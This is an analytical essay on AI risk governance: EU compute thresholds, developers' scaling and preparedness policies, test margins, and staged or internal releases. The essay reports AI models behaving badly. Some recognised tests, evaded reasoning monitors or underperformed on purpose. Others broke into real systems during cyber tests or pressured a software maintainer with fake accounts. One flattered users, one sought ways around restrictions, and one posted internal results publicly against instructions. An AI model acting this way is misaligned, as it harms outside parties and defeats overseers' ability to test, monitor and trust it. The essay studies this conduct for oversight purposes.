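The EU has the quickest formal route to a new threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act tells the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. This doesn't require a new law, although the Parliament and member states may object. But the Commission has been slow. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states that September. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI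 Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in early 2026 listed a review among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April.

Updating the threshold is difficult partly because there can be reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But cheaper compute brings more models and smaller companies above the threshold, and experience may show that many of those models are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler list both developments as reasons for an update. A regulator that follows only the published trend in compute would know that the threshold was out of date, but not whether to raise or lower it.

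Meanwhile, the EU's AI Office has started enforcement. It sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Developers' answers could give the Commission better evidence for setting a new threshold than public estimates of compute.

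### How many models pass

Epoch AI identified 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list whose newest entries date from mid-2025. It estimated that two of them exceeded 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached 10^25 FLOP. The true numbers are certainly higher now.

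Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the EU's threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast a median of 165 models by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306. Thresholds that once covered a few unusual models will therefore soon cover many, and officials will have less time for each.

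Outsiders can't calculate a model's training compute precisely when its developer doesn't publish the numbers of parameters and tokens, and many developers no longer do. Epoch AI estimates some models' compute from their test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2 on models whose compute is known. Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI put at 1.6 × 10^25 by this method, could therefore be on either side of the EU threshold. Such estimates also add very little for regulators, because compute is meant to help them anticipate a model's capability before anyone has tested it.

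Regulators can measure training compute better than outsiders because they can ask developers, and companies that rent out computers could confirm the answers without seeing the developer's methods. Regulators still need a standard way to count compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses for the Commission how to decide with reasonable certainty that a model has passed the threshold, and proposes reviewing the threshold regularly.

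### Whether compute is a good first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to identify which models need further scrutiny. Compute is easy to calculate, outsiders can check it, and it correlates with capability. A developer who used less compute to stay below the threshold would usually end up with a weaker model. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, most small companies would also fall below it. Heim and Koessler think crossing the threshold should lead to reports and tests, and that required safety measures should depend on the test results rather than on compute.

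This limited purpose makes many errors tolerable. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer spends some time and money on tests. The error is more serious when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, and Hooker's argument is mainly about such models.

Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is changing too fast for any fixed threshold, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Better data and training methods let small models beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Models far below the thresholds already produce toxic text and leak private data. And if a law doesn't define exactly which operations count, developers will find ways to stay under the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts much of this and adds that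 fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining.

The difference between Llama and Falcon is less striking in compute than in parameters. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but Llama trained on about four times as many tokens, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Llama also came out about seven months later, and better methods account for part of the difference. A fivefold difference in compute is still enough to put two similar models on opposite sides of a threshold.

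Hooker is right that nobody has shown that danger begins at either figure. Her other objection, that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, is weaker because it is also a good reason to test the largest models first. New dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most effective compute. Those models usually use a lot of raw compute too, because the companies with the best methods also have the most chips.

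A fixed threshold is therefore more useful for discovering a new danger than for containing it. Suppose a test of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP reveals an ability that helps attackers. At the standard rate of progress, other developers could reach the same ability with 10^25 FLOP about 27 months later, or much sooner through distillation. Regulators have to use that time to decide how to respond to the ability itself. The EU chose its threshold in 2023 and had not changed it by 2026.

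### Thresholds that move, and other triggers

Hooker would replace a fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set share of the models released each year. She would also combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company where she worked, recommends thresholds that change over time and a clearer definition of which operations count toward them.

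A threshold that moves with the largest training run would work well for finding new dangers and would keep the workload under control. In Epoch AI's median projection, only about 11 notable models released in 2030 will have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, although more than 200 will have passed 10^26 by then. But a relative threshold would work badly for keeping track of old dangers, because it drops models that may still be dangerous. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, a model at the frontier falls below a tenth of it after about 20 months, even though the model is no safer.

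Capability tests measure something much closer to danger than training compute does. A regulator could set the trigger at a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack without help. Heim and Koessler prefer such tests for deciding on safety measures, but the tests are expensive, they can miss abilities, and a developer can't run them on a model it hasn't yet trained. This last limit matters most if the danger comes from the training run or from use inside the company. The EU's combination of the two measures therefore seems sensible. Compute provides the initial presumption, and evidence about capability can then overturn it or bring a smaller model under the rules.

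Another option is to regulate the company instead of each model. A company that already has to manage its risks can't avoid that duty by replacing pretraining with reinforcement learning or by splitting its work among several smaller models. The regulator also has fewer companies than models to track. But the law needs a test that covers the right companies. The first version of New York's law applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The final version keeps the compute threshold for models but identifies large developers by revenue of more than $500 million. A well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it sells anything would have met the spending test, but it would avoid the stricter duties under the revenue test.

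## How AI developers test for danger as models grow

A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine. A developer also has to decide when to examine them, because a model may gain a dangerous ability during training, months before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first large developer to publish a policy on this. The policy scheduled tests by effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and added a safety margin for abilities that might appear between tests.

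### A margin for the gap between tests

Anthropic (2023) modelled the policy on the containment levels of biology laboratories. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a set of precautions for models up to a certain degree of danger. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which exist for known pathogens, the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built yet. Anthropic left those levels undefined and promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

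Anthropic would test for the next level's dangers after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch capability gains from fine-tuning and new tools. If a test showed warning signs of those dangers and the precautions weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

The alarm had to go off early, and Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin. Let T be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. The alarm should then go off at T/6. In the worst case, a model is just below T/6 at one test and reaches the next with four times as much:

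4 × T/6 ≈ 0.67T.

The alarm now goes off with room for another 1.5-fold rise, so training can continue during the tests. A fourfold margin would leave no room, and with a threefold margin the model could be a third past the danger point before anyone tested it.

Anthropic built in a safety margin by testing models on tasks easier than the ones it feared they might do. Its tests for autonomy used tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would count as a warning sign.

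The faster AI progresses, the sooner a margin runs out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, gives ninefold growth in effective compute per year as an example of a normal rate. At twice that rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in one year, which would normally take two.

| Growth in a year | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time to use up the last 1.5-fold |
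|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 2.2 months |
| 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 months |

With a compute trigger, faster progress brings the next test sooner. At the faster rate, a developer that instead tested every six months could use up the whole sixfold margin before the next test. Even with a compute trigger, a round of tests that took a month would use up nearly all the remaining margin.

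However, nobody knew how to measure the margin. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026) includes its October 2024 admission that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish a sixfold margin. Anthropic could not predict margins with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, so one new technique could have used up most of the margin or exceeded it.

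### From pausing to publishing

Other developers chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI would need a margin of a little over twofold and Google DeepMind one of more than sixfold, though Google DeepMind promised an adequate margin without giving a number.

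The policies relied less on numbers as they developed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but let fine-tuning gains build up for six months before a full assessment. It replaced the sixfold margin with a judgement, supported by informal forecasts, that the model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

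Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy's main sections have no compute trigger. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

Anthropic also changed what it promises to do after a bad result. In 2023 it had promised to pause if its precautions fell behind. Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by arguing that one company might not be able to achieve some precautions for the most capable models alone. It also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model for safety's sake only if it has clear evidence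 that no competitor will soon have one, though it may still pause in other cases.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, finds honesty about constraints better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies will use the change as an excuse. The new policy gives outsiders much more to read, but its promise to make a strong argument for safety is much harder to check than the earlier promise to pause at a stated point.

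OpenAI has moved towards reviews at each stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. Such a review can stop a release. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on asking permission before going beyond a task.

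### When biology tests can't rule danger out

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied ASL-3 precautions. These included separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security against theft of the model.

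This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right when the precautions are manageable, as Anthropic says these were. But we can learn little about the model from the decision. By 2026 Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ended the argument that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Suppose that a dangerous model would always pass such a test, and that a knowledgeable but harmless one would pass 90 percent of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 30 percent to only 32 percent.

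Better evidence has to come from people trying to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial, supported by Anthropic, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted five tasks, some of which made up a core workflow in virology. About half had help from AI models, and the rest had only the internet.

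About 5.2 percent of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it, a difference that chance easily explains. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

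The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because only about nine people completed the core tasks. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by 9 percentage points or nearly doubling it by raising it 6 points.

Models had also advanced by the time the trial was published. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would have tripled between the end of the trial and its publication, and grown about elevenfold by September 2026. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to retest long before then. Anthropic itself complains that such studies are so slow that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A slow trial is still worth running because it shows how much quick tests overstate practical help, but its result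 can't show that a later model is safe.

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. The lower one concerns helping people with basic training make known kinds of weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached it. The trial's result doesn't contradict this, because the models are more than a year of progress apart and Anthropic still acts on risks it can't rule out.

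The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred specialists with the necessary expertise. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump. A trial with novices can't show whether a model crosses the threshold, because the danger lies in what the model adds to a skilled team. Anthropic had reworded the threshold in May 2026 to fit the danger it had in mind more closely, so the November judgment isn't directly comparable with those made under earlier wordings.

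OpenAI used the same reasoning for cybersecurity. In August 2026 it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, which covers models that can attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company applied its strictest security to work on Astra, and that much of this work stayed paused until it met the new standard.

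### What happens when a model recognises a test

A test of ability can underestimate a model if the testers don't draw out its full ability. A test of behaviour can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in five of the tests it mistakes for real situations, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises none of 20 tests, it has about a 1 percent chance of passing them all. If it recognises 18 of them, the chance is 64 percent, so passing them all is very weak evidence that it behaves well.

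According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in November 2026, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had raised test recognition as a weakness in Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. METR is a non-profit that assesses AI models. It takes no payment from the companies for its reviews, although they give it access to their models.

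A model might also do badly on purpose in a test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had another model check a random sample of 1,000 records from such tests of Opus 4.6 for refusals and deliberate failure. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to fail on purpose without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objects that nobody should count on this remaining true, and that it could change just when the danger became serious. The objection is fair, but the check does make careless or openly stated underperformance more likely to be noticed.

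METR's reviews of Anthropic's overall case became more critical in 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low.

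In October METR reviewed that estimate in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

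The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because models lack certain abilities, the conclusion holds only until they gain them. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), so this kind of conclusion needs rechecking more often than it used to.

Tests can also miss harms that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. This separation should keep a scenario's vividness from influencing the estimate of its probability. The Reactor Safety Study's engineers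 also struggled to prove that their list of accidents was complete, but they could at least start from a list of the reactor's parts, such as pumps and valves.

### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, some tests of AI models caused the kind of damage they were meant to prevent. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

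According to a critic quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked this back. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on after seeing signs that the targets were real.

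A separate incident in July gives a better idea of the cause. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, although the model often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful.

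Mistaking reality for a simulation therefore probably doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, unless it disbelieved the testers. The replay also shows that asking a model what is right can be a poor test of what it will do. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved partly because they recognised the test. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

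Developers learned things from the incidents that a sealed and obviously artificial test would probably not have shown them, but the people whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part. The polyoma researchers of the 1970s, by contrast, worked under the strictest containment. The 2023 policy had already listed a model escaping during internal use as a danger, but the cybersecurity tests gave models a reason to attack and mistakenly left them a way out.

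After its own incident in July, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has other models continually try to break out. Its monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work monitored, which is modest if the alternative is exposing people outside the company to the tests.

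### Who sees the results first

The people who decide whether a model goes ahead are usually the first to see the evidence. At Anthropic, staff draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, approve it. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public sees a version with some passages removed up to 30 days after the date the report covers.

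When Anthropic uses an outside reviewer under the policy, it sends the reviewer the report within a week of the board receiving it and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy requires a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic has also invited reviews that weren't required. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

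METR's study of how fast Anthropic is progressing shows that wider access can reveal more. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let its researchers interview employees. The data included scores for unreleased models, and the acceleration was much harder to see without them. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. Crossing that threshold can make outside review compulsory.

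Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster. He also promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood relative to its policy. His argument is a good reason to withhold the causes from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

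Governments get some of this information early, but largely at the developer's invitation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent groups to test Astra before release. Governments may learn much less about models that only a company's own staff use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the California and EU rules, covers publicly released models but covers internal ones only in some cases, for the risk that they evade oversight. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic used the most capable model in its August report only internally.

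## Releasing AI models in stages to learn from use

A developer can also learn about a model by releasing it in stages, either to a few users before many or in a weaker version before a stronger one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write several coherent paragraphs but often drifted into nonsense after that.

### GPT-2's nine-month release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and at first released only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that delaying the larger models gave OpenAI time to study the risks and everyone else time to prepare.

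| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied GPT-2 for OpenAI. OpenAI took the small rise in credibility between the two largest models as a reason to release the largest. An advantage of releasing models in order of size is that earlier releases help developers judge how big the next step is. But the partners had access to the largest model before its release, so some of the most useful evidence came from private research rather than public use.

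Between releases, OpenAI monitored public forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill. By November it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals are much harder to monitor. The lack of observed misuse was therefore fairly good evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about the people most able to do harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on a small set of texts) to write propaganda.

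Detecting GPT-2's text proved difficult. In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, but its own detector reached only about 95 percent. Suppose 1 in 100 articles is machine-written and the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so people would have written 84 percent of the flagged articles. At 99.9 percent accuracy, that share would fall to about 9 percent.

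Critics, including many academic AI researchers, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). The delay also provided less time than it seemed to, since by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

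### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI later made learning from use a general policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches how people use it, and applies what it learns to its safeguards and to the next model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to transforming the world, in which case developers could learn little from weak systems about the system that mattered. OpenAI now expects gradual progress, which would make the current system the best guide to the next one. Its *Our approach to AI safety* adds that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

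The argument depends on each system being similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, but doubted that OpenAI's releases would always be like that. The argument also depends on harm appearing soon enough for the developer to notice and correct it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's dangers, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

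OpenAI now attributes its caution over GPT-2 to its earlier belief that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputes this, saying that releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing the lessons was already iterative deployment. He worries that the new account puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to delay a release. Brundage seems right about the history, since OpenAI did study each size before releasing the next. His worry is also reasonable, because a company can use "learning from deployment" to justify either small, careful steps or releasing everything by default.

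### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

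OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each check showed before the release:

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | It measured approval and patterns of use |
| Expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly off | They noticed its tone and style, but did not name sycophancy |

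OpenAI gave more weight to the users than to the testers and went ahead with the release. A larger trial would probably not have changed its decision, because people often like flattery. A flattering model was at least as likely as an honest one to get good ratings, so good ratings were no evidence that the model was honest. The economic models of trial release assume that a larger trial is more likely to reveal harm, but this is true only if the trial's measurements can detect that harm.

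The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own data that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so even a release that lasted about five days could affect many people.

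OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when the user trial looked good, to ask some volunteers for feedback before certain releases, and to announce even small updates.

The episode is good evidence for iterative deployment in one respect, because within days users exposed a fault that OpenAI's checks had missed, and OpenAI could remove it. But the flattery was unusually easy to notice. A model that slowly made people dependent on it might pass the same checks and attract no complaints for months. Restoring the old version also could not undo anything people had done on the flattering model's advice.

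### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the update because GPT-4o ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the values of its parameters) cannot withdraw the model, because anyone can copy the weights and run it independently. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way. In August 2019, it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to release the largest one, but it could no longer recall the version it had already published.

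The developer of a published model can't force users to install a fix, and people can fine-tune the model to behave in ways the developer tried to prevent. Before publishing a model, a developer therefore needs to consider what a hostile user could make it do, as OpenAI advises.

Publishing weights also lets outsiders study the model in detail and adapt it to needs the developer ignores, which a hosted service may not allow. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the example of adapting a model to languages with too few texts to train one from scratch.

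A developer can try to get the advantages of both by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later. Stability AI planned this for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Research into a model's effects on society usually takes weeks, months or years, so unless the developer keeps the weights secure, a reversible trial can become irreversible before anyone has learned much from it.

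### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), first published on 7 April, announced a much more restricted release. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. The software developer Simon Willison judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

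By 22 May, Anthropic reported, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The results there give a better idea of the model's accuracy:

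| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (91% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 (62% of those checked) |

The model rarely reported a flaw that didn't exist, but it often overstated how serious a flaw was. If the unchecked flaws are like the checked ones, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are both real and serious.

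Repairing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. The count was early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this delay, because it came from a shortage of people to check and fix code. The delay also made the danger clearer, since attackers who get a similar model before the repairs are finished can find the same flaws.

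In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe a flaw before someone fixes it, but it could publish a fair comparison with rival models without exposing any flaw. The Firefox result suggests that Mythos improves on Anthropic's earlier model, but doesn't compare it with competitors' models. The UK AI Security Institute provided better evidence on the danger when it found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

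Anthropic also controlled who got access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose early users, partly because testers chosen by a developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so it saw the restriction as a temporary head start for defenders.

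Anthropic later developed the Claude Fable models for the public, with safeguards that block or limit their help in dangerous areas, and kept the Mythos models for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 until the government approved its return to a set of US organisations. In October, Glasswing's members moved into a permanent programme with three levels of access for security professionals. A developer can therefore stage the release of particular abilities as well as whole models, though this depends on the safeguards working.

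### Keeping a model inside the company

The most cautious first stage is to let only the company's own staff use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports what staff learned from a model designed to work alone for very long periods: when a restriction blocked its task, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this because they covered shorter tasks and single actions, and a sequence of actions could be unacceptable even when each one looked acceptable.

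OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It then restored limited access, and in July reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

However, some mistakes made during internal use can't be reversed. In one case, the model posted a research result on a public site despite instructions to share it only within the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen the method and later used it.

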